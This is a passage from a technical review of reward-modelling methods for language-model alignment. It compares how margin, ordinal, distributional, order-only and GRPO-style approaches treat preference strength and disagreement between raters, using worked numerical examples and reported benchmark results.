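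and puts the resulting gap into the ordinary Bradley–Terry loss. He and colleagues had three language models rate about 60,000 pairs for the size of the difference and for confidence that the label was right. They multiplied the two ratings and converted the product into a factor between 0.03 and 0.3, which takes the place of λ.

They also show that such a factor has a different effect from weighting a comparison more heavily in the loss. Doubling the weight doubles the push on the gap at every gap size, whereas doubling the consistency doubles the push at a gap of 0 but cuts it to about a tenth at a gap of 3, where the model already predicts the choice with near certainty. With 75 votes against 25, the opposing pushes balance at a gap of 0.55 if consistency is 2 and at 2.20 if it is 0.5. Weighting the pair by 2 or 0.5 leaves the balance at 1.10.

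This creates a problem for He and colleagues' recipe. A severe, clear-cut error gets a high factor, so the assistant learns quickly from it at first, but the opposing votes then balance at a smaller change in the assistant's probabilities. For gaps to measure strength, severity should count toward the strength, and only confidence should count toward the consistency. On AlpacaEval, a benchmark in which an AI judge compares answers, the recipe improved the length-adjusted win rate on only two of four models, compared with DPO using a tuned single factor.

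### Labels for how much better

Developers can also ask raters directly. Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (2025), in *HelpSteer2-Preference*, had three to five people judge each pair of responses as "slightly better", "better" or "much better" in one direction or the other, which they coded as 1, 2 and 3. There are several ways to use such grades. The margin loss from Llama 2 subtracts the grade from the gap. Wang and colleagues proposed a scaled loss, which multiplies the ordinary loss by the grade,

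loss = m × log( 1 + e^(−(r(chosen) − r(rejected))) ),

so that a "much better" vote counts as three "slightly better" votes. Afsharrad, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Binary Preferences*, describe a further option, soft labels, which turn each grade into a target probability, for instance 75% for "slightly better" and 95% for a strong preference.

These losses give very different results on the earlier example if the sixty raters say A is slightly better and the forty say B is much better.

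| Loss | What the grade does | Learned gap |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary Bradley–Terry | nothing | A by 0.41 |
| Margin | reduces the gap by 1 or 3 inside the loss | A by 0.40 |
| Scaled | counts a vote once or three times | B by 0.69 |
| Soft labels | sets a target of 75% or 95% | B by 0.12 |

The margin loss barely reflects how strongly a minority prefers its choice. The margin keeps each vote pushing on the reward gap for longer, but a vote's force never exceeds 1, so forty votes never push with a total force above forty. Margins enlarge gaps where raters agree but do little where a strong minority opposes a mild majority, which is the case that motivates this view. The scaled loss can let a strong minority outweigh a mild majority, because the label coding counts each strong vote as three mild ones.

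Wang and colleagues compared the losses by training reward models built from Llama-3.1-70B and testing them on RewardBench, which measures how often a model scores the better of two responses higher. The models trained with the ordinary and margin losses both scored 91.5, and the model trained with the scaled loss scored 92.7. This result shows that strength labels can help a reward model order responses, but it is not evidence that the sizes of the gaps are right, because RewardBench checks only the sign of each gap.

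The data preparation also removed much of the disagreement that strength labels might have described. For each pair, Wang and colleagues averaged only the three most similar judgments. If three raters call A slightly better and two call B much better, this procedure records A as slightly better, whereas the average of all five favours B by 0.6. They also dropped pairs whose three closest judgments differed by more than two grades, and pairs that averaged to a tie. Cohen's kappa, a standard measure of agreement, rose from 0.489 on the raw labels to 0.878, but some of that rise is an automatic result of discarding judgments that disagree.

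### Ordinal models with estimated cut-offs

Someone has to pick the 1, 2 and 3 in these losses. Afsharrad and colleagues instead estimate from the data how large a gap has to be before raters switch from one label to the next. They assume that a rater perceives the reward gap plus some random error and reports the grade whose interval contains the result. Writing σ(x) for 1 / (1 + e^(−x)), the probability of a grade that lies between cut-offs a and b is

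P(grade) = σ(b − gap) − σ(a − gap).

With cut-offs at 0.5, 1.5 and 2.5 and their negatives, a gap of 1 gives "about equal" a probability of 20%, "slightly better" 24% and "much better" 18%. With the same cut-offs, the sixty and the forty give a gap of 0.43 in favour of B. Training adjusts the cut-offs and the scores together to maximise the probability of the observed grades.

If nothing constrains them, the scores and cut-offs in this procedure can grow without limit. Afsharrad and colleagues prove that if a model already puts every gap in the right interval, multiplying all scores and cut-offs by the same number above 1 always lowers the loss. To prevent this, they add a penalty on the squared cut-offs, so the scale of the gaps depends on the penalty as well as the raters.

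They trained three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters separately on the datasets HelpSteer2 and HelpSteer3, and tested them on the benchmarks RewardBench and RM-Bench. The ordinal model with symmetric cut-offs had the highest average in seven of the twelve combinations of model, dataset and benchmark. In the other five, a margin, scaled or soft-label loss or a different ordinal loss did better.

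The more relevant test is whether the model predicts the grades themselves. On 448 held-out pairs from HelpSteer2, it got the exact grade 29.7% of the time and came within one grade 72.5% of the time. Judging by the mix of labels that Wang and colleagues report, always predicting a tie would be exactly right on about 22% of pairs and within one grade on about 55%. So the model learned something about strength, though not a great deal. (Afsharrad and colleagues also quote 55% and 85%, but the figures for the test set are the lower ones.)

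They also report that the ordinal model made 282 errors on RewardBench, against 433 for an ordinary one, and that its average error was 0.50, against 3.83. Only the error counts can be compared fairly, because the two losses put gaps on different scales, and a model with smaller gaps throughout will also make smaller errors.

Estimating the cut-offs does not remove the problem of consistency, because the formula measures gaps in units of the raters' random error. A hurried crowd would make larger random errors than a careful one, so its cut-offs would be closer together even if both crowds used the words in the same way. Fitting separate cut-offs for each crowd could reveal this difference in consistency, provided that both mean the same thing by "much better".

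### Ranking comparisons by signs of strength

Most datasets have no labels for preference strength, but they may record how long a rater took to choose. People tend to choose faster when they have a strong preference. Reading speed and prompt length also vary, so the same response time may reflect different preference strengths. Kaufmann and colleagues designed ResponseRank to use such signals only as relative evidence, within groups where the comparison is fair.

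ResponseRank first sorts the comparisons into groups, for instance one per rater. Within a group it ranks them from fastest to slowest and adds an artificial last item with a fixed gap of 0. The reward model then learns gaps that make this ranking probable under the Plackett–Luce model, an extension of Bradley–Terry from pairs to rankings. The model treats a ranking as a series of picks, where the chance of picking comparison i next is

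e^(gap i) / (sum of e^(gap) over everything still unranked).

If one rater makes a quick choice with a gap of 1.7 and a slow one with a gap of 0.5, the chance that the quick one comes first is 5.47 / (5.47 + 1.65 + 1) = 67%, and the chance that the slow one then beats the artificial item is 1.65 / (1.65 + 1) = 62%. Training raises the product of these two probabilities. This pushes every gap above zero, in favor of the rater's choice, because the artificial item has to come last. It also increases the quick choice's gap relative to the slow one's, because the quick choice has to come first. When a group has only one comparison, the loss is exactly the Bradley–Terry loss, so developers can mix data with and without a strength signal.

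The method uses only the order of the signals, so one very slow answer has no outsized effect. It also avoids comparing one person's response time with another's. But it still puts the gaps it learns on a single scale for everybody.

On simulated data, where Kaufmann and colleagues knew the true preference strengths, ResponseRank matched the Bradley–Terry model with 61 to 83% as much data. They also tested it on human choices from MultiPref, which has four labels per pair, and evaluated the reward models on RewardBench 2. These results depended on which signal of preference strength they used. Response times did poorly, possibly because raters spent part of the recorded time filling in other questions. The raters' own "slight" or "clear" labels raised accuracy by 0.6 points, which was not statistically significant. Agreement among the four raters raised it by 3.0 points.

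The best signal was therefore the share of raters who made the same choice, which is what vote counting uses. The experiment supports the training procedure more than it supports measuring preference strength separately. Response time is also ambiguous, since a quick answer can come from a strong preference or from not reading properly. Grouping by rater corrects for people who are always fast, but not for someone who hurries through the last twenty prompts of a shift.

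### Uncertainty-normalised margins

Khorasani and colleagues combine strength labels with a noise scale that varies by prompt, and they do so inside DPO. Let the gap be the difference between the DPO scores of the chosen and rejected responses, let k be the strength label from 1 to 3, and let q be a positive number for each prompt, the prompt scale. They tried two losses:

loss 1 = log( 1 + e^(−(gap / q − τk)) )

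loss 2 = log( 1 + e^(−(gap − τk) / q) ),

where τ sets the size of the margins. Their main experiments use τ = 1 and a DPO penalty weight λ of 0.05. With q = 1 both reduce to DPO with strength-based margins, and with τ = 0 as well they reduce to plain DPO.

The placement of the margin determines whether uncertain prompts require a larger reward gap. For a "much better" label on a prompt with q = 2, the exponent in loss 1 reaches zero at a gap of 6. In loss 2, it reaches zero at a gap of 3 regardless of q, and the larger scale only makes the loss less sensitive to changes in the gap on either side of that point.

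A developer cannot simply estimate q for each prompt, because 22,112 of the 22,756 training prompts from HelpSteer3 had only one pair of responses. Khorasani and colleagues instead learn how the scale depends on features of the prompt:

1. They split the prompts into five equal parts, or folds, and train five pilot assistants. Each pilot learns from four folds, with strength-based margins and q fixed at 1.
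2. They compute the gap of every training comparison using the pilot that did not see its prompt. A pilot would look too successful on comparisons it had trained on.
3. They pool these gaps and train one small network to predict q from the prompt. The network minimises loss 2 with the gaps held fixed, plus a penalty of 0.01 × (log q)², averaged over prompts. They keep q between 0.5 and 2 and its geometric mean over the training prompts at 1.
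4. They freeze the network and train the final assistant with the fitted scales.

The fitting step raises q where a pilot's gap falls short of the margin and lowers it where the gap exceeds the margin. If the gap is 2 below the margin, raising q from 1 to 2 cuts the loss from 2.13 to 1.31. If it is 2 above, lowering q from 1 to 0.5 cuts the loss from 0.13 to 0.02. When its own gap is near the margin, the final assistant therefore learns less strongly from the kinds of prompt on which the pilots' gaps fell short.

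Khorasani and colleagues also use a version of loss 2 that corrects for length. A DPO score adds up contributions from every token, or word fragment, so long responses tend to produce larger and more variable gaps. The corrected version divides each response's log-ratio by its number of tokens before taking the difference. To keep the gaps roughly the same size, they raise λ from 0.05 to 18.225, which is 0.05 times the median length of 364.5 tokens.

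They trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on HelpSteer3 with each method and compared the answers with those of the same model trained with plain DPO. The table gives the share of 800 test prompts on which each method beat plain DPO, counting each tie as half a win. SimPO, an established alternative, also corrects for length but uses no reference policy.

| Training method | Win rate against plain DPO | 95% interval |
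|---|---|---|
| Strength-based margins only | 54.75% | 51.38–58.19 |
| Loss 1 | 53.31% | 49.87–56.69 |
| Loss 2 | 55.81% | 52.38–59.19 |
| SimPO | 58.94% | 55.56–62.38 |
| Loss 2 with length correction, q fixed at 1 | 56.56% | 53.13–60.00 |
| Loss 2 with length correction, learned q | 65.31% | 62.00–68.56 |

The last two rows differ only in the prompt scale, so they best isolate its effect. Head to head on the same 800 prompts, the assistant with the learned scale beat the one with the constant scale 57.69% of the time. Without the length correction, the benefit was much less clear, with loss 2 only about one point above margins alone. The learned scale also requires extra computation because the developer has to train five pilots first.

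The judge was a reward model, Skywork-Reward-V2, not a person, and the answer it scored higher won. Counting wins uses only the sign of the judge's gap on each prompt, so differences in its scale between prompts don't affect the result, but any preferences it learned from its own pooled raters still do. A check with a different judge gave results in the same direction. On 805 AlpacaEval instructions, GPT-4.1 compared each assistant's answers with stored answers from GPT-4 Turbo. The length-adjusted win rates were 21.62% for the learned scale, 17.83% for the constant scale and 16.39% for plain DPO. Each method was trained only once, so the intervals in the table reflect the choice of test prompts but not variation between training runs.

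Khorasani and colleagues do not claim that the fitted scale recovers annotation noise. The scale may also reflect uncertain raters, hard or unclear prompts, or mistakes by the pilots. They prove that known margins can in some cases identify a prompt's scale, but the proof does not cover the procedure they use. In an earlier variant, they trained a network to predict how widely the raters' labels would spread on each pair, and set the scale from its predictions. On held-out prompts, the predictions had a correlation of only 0.015 with the actual spread, but a 1-billion-parameter assistant trained with that scale still beat plain DPO on 54% of the 800 prompts.

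## The view that one number per response is not enough

A mild preference and a firm split over values can produce the same reward gap because the Bradley–Terry model can express disagreement only by shrinking the gap, as *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* points out. Some researchers therefore want a reward model to predict a range of scores for each response, so that developers can tell disagreement from a mild preference. Some of these models predict a mean and a variance, and others predict a probability for each rating on a scale. Developers can also train several reward models, called an ensemble, and measure how much their scores for the same response differ.

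### A mean and a spread for each response

Siththaranjan and colleagues introduced distributional preference learning in the paper that contains the Borda theorem. Their reward model predicts how the score of a response varies with hidden context, for instance from one rater to another. In the simpler version, the network has two outputs per response, a mean μ and a spread σ, and the score follows a normal distribution (the bell curve) with that mean and standard deviation. The difference between two independent normal scores is also normal, so

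P(A over B) = Φ( (μA − μB) / √(σA² + σB²) ),

where Φ(x) is the chance that a standard normal variable falls below x. The loss is −log of this probability for the response the rater chose. If every response has the same spread, this is nearly the Bradley–Terry model, because the two curves have almost the same shape.

The second output matters when one response divides people more than another. In the earlier example with 100 raters and three responses, the best single scores missed every vote share by about 14 percentage points. If A instead has a mean of 6 and a spread of 20, B a mean of 1.8 and a spread of 1, and C a mean of 0 and a spread of 1, the formula predicts 58% for A over B, 62% for A over C and 90% for B over C. The actual shares were 60%, 60% and 90%. A needs such a large spread because sixty raters put it first and forty put it last.

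Siththaranjan and colleagues also tried a version without the bell curve. For each response, the network assigns a probability to each of ten evenly spaced scores from 0 to 1. A's win probability is the chance that a score drawn for A exceeds one drawn for B, with a tie counting as half a win. This version can represent raters split into two opposed groups, which a single bell curve cannot. In both versions, the spread is meant to reflect hidden context rather than a shortage of data, so it should remain however many labels a developer collects.

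The spreads also give a measure of how much hidden context a whole dataset contains,

r² = variance of the means / (variance of the means + average σ²).

An r² near 1 means that the responses themselves explain nearly all the variation in scores. The mean-and-spread model gave 0.89 on Anthropic's helpfulness comparisons, 0.77 on the harmlessness comparisons and 0.53 on the two together. To test this, Siththaranjan and colleagues had to strengthen the hidden context, because the prompt in the original data usually showed whether the rater was judging help or harm. They had GPT-3.5 relabel a random half of the comparisons by the opposite standard. The level of r² also means little by itself. The ten-score version gave 0.53 on the harmlessness data alone, the same as the mean-and-spread model gave on the mixture. Comparisons also don't determine how the scores for one prompt relate to those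 for another, so the variance of the means across prompts is partly arbitrary.

### Fitting graded votes

Zhang and colleagues objected that the 2023 loss ignores ties and how strongly raters prefer a response, and that it treats the two scores as independent. Their model still predicts a mean and a spread for each response, but it divides the distribution of the difference between the two scores into ranges, one for each label. The table shows the predicted votes for two pairs in which A and B have equal means. The score difference has a spread of 0.5 in the first pair and 3 in the second.

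| Label | Score of A minus score of B | Votes if the spread is 0.5 | Votes if the spread is 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A much better | 1.5 or more | 0.1% | 30.9% |
| A slightly better | 0.5 to 1.5 | 15.7% | 12.5% |
| Tie | −0.5 to 0.5 | 68.3% | 13.2% |
| B slightly better | −1.5 to −0.5 | 15.7% | 12.5% |
| B much better | −1.5 or less | 0.1% | 30.9% |

An ordinary reward model would learn a gap of 0 for both pairs, even though the first is a near tie and the second splits the raters into two camps. Fixing the cut-offs in advance, rather than estimating them as Afsharrad and colleagues do, gives the means and spreads a definite unit.

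A rater who likes one of two similar responses will probably like the other, so their scores tend to rise and fall together. With a correlation of ρ between them, the spread of the difference is

√(σA² + σB² − 2ρσAσB).

Zhang and colleagues set the correlation ρ to the share of raters who called the pair a tie, multiplied by a factor of 0, 0.5 or 1 that they chose on development data. Suppose both responses have equal means and a spread of 1, and three quarters of the raters call the pair a tie. The model predicts that 28% of raters will call a tie if there is no correlation, and 52% if ρ = 0.75. Without the correlation, the model could match the ties only by shrinking both spreads, which would make each response look less divisive than it is.

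The correlation is available only during training, because it depends on the votes. After training, the model gives only a mean and a spread for each response. If both spreads are wide, these outputs don't show whether the same people like both responses or each response has its own supporters.

The loss compares the predicted shares of the five labels with the actual shares,

loss = Σ actual share × log( actual share / predicted share ),

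which is the Kullback–Leibler divergence again. It needs every vote, because a majority label contains no information about the spread. If the only label on a pair is "A slightly better", the best fit is a mean difference of about 1 and a spread of 0, however much the raters disagreed.

The fitted spreads are only approximate. To keep training stable, Zhang and colleagues replaced Φ with the logistic curve, added 0.1 to every spread, and added 0.05 to the probability of every label before rescaling. With five labels, the model can therefore never give any label a probability above 84%, even when the raters are unanimous.

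On 500 held-out pairs from each dataset, the model agreed with raters' preferences 66.4% of the time on MultiPref and 68.4% on HelpSteer2. A Bradley–Terry model trained on majority labels scored 66.3% and 68.3%. A model trained on all the votes with the 2023 loss scored only 53.3% and 57.4%. So a spread need not make a model worse at ordering responses, though the choice of loss matters a good deal. These scores don't measure how well the spreads identify pairs that divide raters.

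### Predicting the ratings themselves

The HelpSteer2 raters also scored each response individually from 1 to 5. Zhang and colleagues trained another model, with the same kind of loss, to predict the share of raters who would give each score. If two raters give a response 1 and two give it 5, the average is 3, the same as if all four had given it 3. A bell curve fitted to the split scores would peak at 3, which nobody gave, whereas five separate shares show both groups. Zhang and colleagues measure how divisive a response is by multiplying the predicted probability of a 1 by that of a 5. If the predictions match the raters' scores, this gives 0.25 for the split scores and 0 for the unanimous ones.

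This approach needs ratings of single responses, and it assumes that a rating of 4 means the same thing to every rater. Its accuracy on HelpSteer2 was 65.9%, about two points below the Bradley–Terry models, but a difference of that size on 500 pairs could be due to chance.

*Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) describes a way to learn a distribution over ratings from choices between responses. The prompt asks a language model to score one response from 1 to 9, and the developer reads off the probability that the model gives to each digit as its next token. The win probability is the chance that a score drawn for A is strictly higher than one drawn for B,

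P(A over B) = Σ pA(i) × [ pB(1) + … + pB(i − 1) ], summed over i from 1 to 9.

If the scores are continuous instead, and their difference follows a logistic distribution of fixed width, this reduces to the Bradley–Terry model. With the same 32-billion-parameter language model, the new loss beat the Bradley–Terry loss by 1.1 to 2.1 points on every benchmark.

But this formula counts a tie as a win for neither response, which changes what the spread means. Suppose two responses are practically identical, so raters choose between them at random and the model gives both the same distribution. If that distribution puts all its probability on 5, neither response can win and the loss is infinite. The loss is lowest when all nine scores are equally likely, which gives each response a 44% chance of winning. Training therefore pushes the model towards this even spread, even though raters have no real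 disagreement about the pair. Counting a tie as half a win, as Siththaranjan and colleagues do, avoids the problem.

The paper presents distributions with several peaks as a way to capture disagreement, but an appendix limits this to raters who choose the same response and differ over how much better it is. This excludes firm splits over values, in which people choose opposite responses.

*Diffusion Reward Models* (Wang, He and colleagues, 2026) predicts a distribution of scores for each response without fixing its shape in advance, because a bell curve has only one peak and a list of ratings cannot represent scores between its steps. The method starts from a random number, and a small network removes noise from it step by step, guided by a language model's internal representation of the prompt and response, until a score remains. Repeating this many times gives a histogram that can take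 any shape. For datasets that contain only choices, the method creates training scores by placing the winner and loser of each comparison one unit apart around zero. A response that appears in only one comparison then has a single target, so any variety in its predicted scores must come from similar responses that won some comparisons and lost others.

### Turning the distribution back into one reward

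Training the assistant still requires one number per response, usually the mean of the distribution. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* uses the average rating because taking the most probable rating produced many ties and lowered benchmark results by 8.7 to 17.5%. It also proposes subtracting a penalty for the distribution's variance, but does not test this. Siththaranjan and colleagues used a lower quantile, the score below which only a small, specified share of the distribution falls.

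Suppose a cautious answer A and a blunt answer B to a moral question both have a mean of 1, but A has a spread of 0.5 and B has a spread of 2. The model predicts that raters will split evenly between them.

| Reward | A | B | Reward gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Mean minus half the variance | 0.88 | −1 | A by 1.88 |
| 10% quantile | 0.36 | −1.56 | A by 1.92 |
| 1% quantile | −0.16 | −3.65 | A by 3.49 |
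| 90% quantile | 1.64 | 3.56 | B by 1.92 |

With a penalty weight of λ = 1 and a reference policy that gives both answers equal probability, training on the mean leaves the odds even, while training on the 1% quantile makes A 33 times as likely as B. The gap of 3.49 between their 1% quantiles would, in an ordinary reward model, mean that 97% of raters preferred A. B would have to win about 95% of the votes to match A's 1% quantile, so a small group that strongly dislikes a response nearly has a veto over it. In the example with three responses, A ranks first by mean but last by 1% quantile.

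A near-veto makes sense when the dislike is about harm. Siththaranjan and colleagues tested the 1% quantile on 187 pairs of responses, one safe and one harmful, to jailbreak prompts, which try to trick an assistant into giving harmful answers. An ordinary reward model trained on the mixed helpfulness and harmlessness data scored the harmful response higher in 25% of pairs. The ten-score model did so in 32% of pairs when they used the mean and 13% when they used the 1% quantile. For the bell-curve model, the figures were 31% and 20%. Both models therefore did worse than the ordinary one with the mean and better with the quantile. On ordinary prompts, the ten-score model chose the more helpful response 66.2% of the time with either the mean or the quantile, against 68.2% for the ordinary reward model. These figures come from the data that GPT-3.5 had partly relabelled, and they compare scores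 only, with no assistant trained on them.

Critics can fairly say that a developer who takes the mean gains little from the extra output. But storing the spread lets the developer choose different quantiles for different prompts, perhaps a low one for questions about medication and a high one for poems, where an answer that some readers love may be worth more than one that nobody minds. Developers can also use the spread directly to find divisive pairs, which Zhang and colleagues suggest removing from the assistant's training or handling separately. The votes don't determine which quantile is right, because choosing one means deciding whose objections count.

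### Carelessness inside the spread

Hidden context includes careless errors as well as differences in values, so both widen the spread. If carelessness widens the spreads of two responses equally, a lower quantile takes the same amount off both scores, and the gap still equals the difference in means. But a lower quantile distorts the gap when one response is harder to judge. Suppose that a long technical answer and a short plain one both have a mean of 1, but raters' errors give the long answer a spread of 1.5 and the short one a spread of 1. The 1% quantile then favours the short answer by 1.16, although the raters all want the same thing. Training on that reward would teach the assistant to avoid answers that are hard to judge.

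The size of a reward gap also depends on the unit used to measure the spread, and preference choices alone cannot determine that unit. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* therefore adds two rough quality labels per response.

A third source of spread in predicted scores is the model's own uncertainty. *Z-Reward* (2026), a paper on scoring generated images, notes that annotators usually give one score per image, and treats the predicted distribution as the model's uncertainty between neighbouring scores. Most text datasets have one vote per pair, so a wide spread from a model trained on them may only mean that the training data contained few similar examples.

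The shape of the distribution may help to distinguish rater error from disagreement over values. Small errors of judgement should scatter ratings around one peak, while a firm split over values should produce two. Wang and colleagues report that their diffusion model's histograms have more peaks for responses where repeated human ratings disagree more. The test works only if careless raters make small mistakes, because someone who misreads the question and gives a good answer 1 out of 5 also adds to the second peak.

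## The view that only the order of responses should count

Vote counts, preference strengths and score distributions all give the size of a reward gap a meaning. Some researchers think the size is too unreliable to use, and that a reward model only has to rank the responses to each prompt correctly. The earlier examples support this view, because the gap for the same 75 to 25 split ranged from 1.10 to 1.78 depending on the label processing and the loss, but A always had the higher reward.

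Nishimori, Zhang and colleagues (2025) proved in *On Symmetric Losses for Robust Policy Optimization with Noisy Preferences* that if a reward ranks every pair of responses as the true reward does, the policy that maximises the penalised objective has a higher average true reward than the reference policy. The amount of improvement still depends on the gaps between the rewards. Suppose three responses have true strengths of 10, 1 and 0, the reference policy gives them equal probability, and the penalty weight λ is 1. The reference policy then averages 3.67. Training on rewards of 2, 1 and 0 raises the average to 6.90, while training on 0.2, 0.1 and 0 raises it to only 4.00.

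The theorem also assumes that training can set the probability of each response separately. That assumption fails in the earlier medication example, because the assistant can't tell in advance whether its bold answer will be correct or dangerous. The vote-based gaps ranked the answers correctly, yet training on them made the assistant bolder when it should have become more cautious.

Evidence from simulated control tasks is mixed. In one task, Kaufmann and colleagues found that a policy trained on ResponseRank's rewards consistently beat one trained on Bradley–Terry rewards, although the two reward models were similarly accurate. In another task, ResponseRank led by 5,345 points to 5,084, but this gap was smaller than the variation between training runs and disappeared when the researchers added a little noise to the true reward.

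### Training for order alone

Sun and colleagues call a reward model order-consistent if it always gives the better response the higher score. They argue that this is all a developer needs to sample many responses and keep the best one. Nobody observes the true scores, so they measure how often the model's order matches the raters' choices. They prove that a model with a very high match rate also ranks most pairs correctly, as long as most pairs are clear enough for raters to judge. But the proof requires the model to match more than 85% of the choices. If raters split 75 to 25 on every pair, no model can match more than 75% of their choices, so the guarantee doesn't cover such data.

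For training, they replace the Bradley–Terry model with an ordinary classifier that takes one response at a time and predicts whether it won its comparison. The log-odds of winning serve as the score. In the earlier example with 100 raters and three responses, A won 60% of its votes, B 65% and C 25%, so a classifier free to score each response separately would give them 0.41, 0.62 and −1.10. B comes first, as it does under Bradley–Terry, because both methods rank by average share of the vote. The order therefore still depends on which responses the raters compared and on how the careless votes were distributed.

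The classifier doesn't equalise scales either. Suppose a prompt has only two responses. If the careful group prefers one of them 88% of the time, their scores are 2 and −2, a gap of 4. If the hurried group prefers it 62% of the time, the gap is 1. The first gap is four times the second, so a developer who uses this objective has to ignore the gap sizes afterwards.

Nishimori and colleagues use a loss that does remove the size. Write z for the gap in favour of the response the rater chose. Their losses satisfy

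loss(z) + loss(−z) = K,

where K is a constant. One example is 1 / (1 + e^z), for which K = 1. If random slips reverse a share ε of the labels, the average loss becomes

(1 − ε) × loss(z) + ε × loss(−z) = (1 − 2ε) × loss(z) + εK.

As long as ε is below one half, the rewards that minimise the new loss are the same as those that would minimise the loss on clean labels. Under the ordinary loss, the same labelling errors shrink the gap. The new loss also keeps falling as the gap grows, whether the votes split 75 to 25 or 51 to 49, so the fitted gap no longer reflects how much the raters agree.

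With the three responses, this loss ranks A first, then B, then C, because that order contradicts the fewest votes (90 of 300, compared with 110 if B comes first). The classifier put B first using the same votes. When raters disagree, the view that only the order matters doesn't determine which order is right.

Sun and colleagues tested their classifier with existing reward models standing in for human raters. They trained models on 40,000 simulated choices, of which between 5% and 38% were wrong, and used each model to pick the best of 500 responses. The classifiers generally did better and worsened less as errors increased, but Bradley–Terry models did better when fewer than 10% of the labels were wrong. Picking the best of 500 uses only the order of the responses, so the test could not show whether gap sizes would have helped in training an assistant. The simulated raters within each run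 had the same consistency, so the test didn't cover mixed raters.

### Comparing responses to different prompts

An assistant's answers to the same prompt are often similar in quality, so raters choose between them almost at random. Sun and colleagues propose asking raters to compare responses to different prompts, which tend to differ more. If the true scores of responses to each prompt follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, and raters have a consistency of 1, raters label 67.5% of same-prompt pairs correctly. If the average score also varies between prompts with a standard deviation of 1, the variance of the score difference is twice as large for cross-prompt pairs, and raters label 72.5% of them correctly.

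In the simulations, models trained on cross-prompt choices beat those trained on same-prompt choices. The advantage was largest when the two responses to the same prompt were close in quality, and it shrank when they were the best and worst of ten.

A reward model can easily score a poem and an answer about tax on one scale, but it's much less clear how people would compare them. They might prefer the poem because they like the request better. Same-prompt comparisons leave a constant in the reward undetermined for each prompt. Cross-prompt labels would determine that constant, so any such preferences between requests would affect it.

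### Win probabilities as rewards

Another way to limit the effect of scale is to convert the scores into win probabilities before training the assistant. Poddar, Wan and colleagues (2024), in *Personalizing Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Variational Preference Learning*, did this for a reward model that adapts to individual users. A network reads a few of a user's choices and summarises them as a short code, and the reward model takes that code as an extra input. They found that different codes produced rewards on vastly different scales, which makes it hard to train one policy for all users. They therefore replaced each score with

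new reward for A = average over B of 1 / (1 + e^(−(r(A) − r(B)))),

where B runs over other items from the data. The new reward always lies between 0 and 1.

This limits differences in scale without removing them. When a prompt has only two responses, each is compared only with the other, so the careful group's gap of 2 becomes 0.88 − 0.12 = 0.76 and the hurried group's gap of 0.5 becomes 0.62 − 0.38 = 0.24. The careful group's gap is still about three times as large. Gaps of 8 and 2 become 0.999 and 0.76, which are much closer. The new reward is also the Borda score that the model predicts, so this technique belongs with the vote-counting view at least as much as with the order view.

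Poddar and colleagues compared several ways of scaling rewards on a simulated maze in which users preferred different goals. Win probabilities gave the highest success rate. They called dividing each user's rewards by the mean "catastrophic". The arbitrary constant in every score probably explains part of this, because it can make the mean negative. Dividing scores of 1 and −2 by their mean of −0.5, for example, gives −2 and 4, which reverses the order. On a robot-arm task, dividing by the largest reward did about as well as win probabilities. They did not train a language model on these rewards.

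For language models, *A Unified Pairwise Framework for RLHF* (2025) uses the probability of beating one fixed reference answer as the reward. Raising the gap over that answer from 0 to 2 adds 0.38 to the reward, while raising it from 4 to 6 adds less than 0.02. An assistant that already beats the reference answer easily therefore gains little reward by improving further. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a related problem in training the language model Beam. Rewards computed from an AI judge's preference logits, the raw numbers behind its choice, were close to the maximum even when two answers barely differed. Using only the judge's choice between the answers as the reward worked better.

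### Standardising within a prompt

Developers can also remove the scale during the assistant's training. Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which DeepSeek used to train its reasoning model R1-Zero, samples a group of responses to each prompt and rescales their rewards. Vojnovic and Yun (2025), in *What is the Alignment Objective of GRPO?*, give the formula as

standardised reward = (reward − group mean) / group standard deviation.

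If the hurried crowd's reward model gives two responses 0 and 0.5, the mean and the standard deviation are both 0.25, so the standardised rewards are −1 and +1. If the careful crowd's model gives them 0 and 2, the mean and the standard deviation are both 1, and the standardised rewards are again −1 and +1. Standardising removes the fourfold difference between the crowds' reward gaps, so the assistant learns as much from a medical prompt as from a programming prompt.

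But rewards of 0 and 0.02 also become −1 and +1. If the two responses are equally good and the 0.02 gap comes only from which raters happened to see them, training pushes the assistant at full strength towards a response picked by chance. The order is least reliable when the gap is smallest. With 25 votes on a pair, the majority picks the less popular response about 42% of the time if the true split is 52 to 48, but less than 1% of the time if it is 75 to 25.

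The effect on the final policy can be large. Vojnovic and Yun's analysis, which ignores GRPO's limit on the size of each update, implies that with groups of two the outcome depends only on which reward is higher. If the reference policy gives two responses equal probability and the penalty weight is 0.04, the default in a widely used training library, the higher-scoring response ends at 98% probability whether it leads by 0.02 or 2. Ordinary penalised training with the same weight would raise it to only 62% for a lead of 0.02.

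With groups of two, standardising therefore fully satisfies the order view. It conflicts with the vote-counting view, because a pair that splits raters 60 to 40 gets the same push as one that splits them 95 to 5. It also conflicts with the view that gaps should show preference strength, although it removes the differences in consistency that people who hold that view complain about. A developer can still standardise a quantile of a predicted score distribution, but the size of the resulting gap no longer matters.

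In larger groups, standardising removes the prompt's overall scale but keeps more than the order. Rewards of 0, 0.1 and 2 become −0.76, −0.65 and 1.41, so the third response is still far ahead. Keeping the relative gaps makes the result sensitive to a single wrong score, a problem that *Dual-Channel Robust Group-Relative Policy Optimization via Advantage and Sequence-Weight Estimation* (2026) analyses. After standardising rewards of 0, 1, 2 and 3, the first and third responses are 1.79 apart. If an error turns the 3 into 100, they are only 0.05 apart, and the assistant learns almost nothing about which is better.

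Replacing each score with its win rate, the share of the other scores in the group that it beats, would prevent this, because the scores (0, 1, 2, 3) and (0, 1, 2, 100) both become (0, 1/3, 2/3, 1). *Pref-GRPO* (2025) reports that training an image generator directly on a reward model's scores made its images drift towards a dark style, and that converting the same model's scores into win rates substantially reduced the drift. Win rates still exaggerate near ties, since the scores (0, 0.01, 0.02, 0.03) give the same four win rates.

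### Scaling by batch or by dataset

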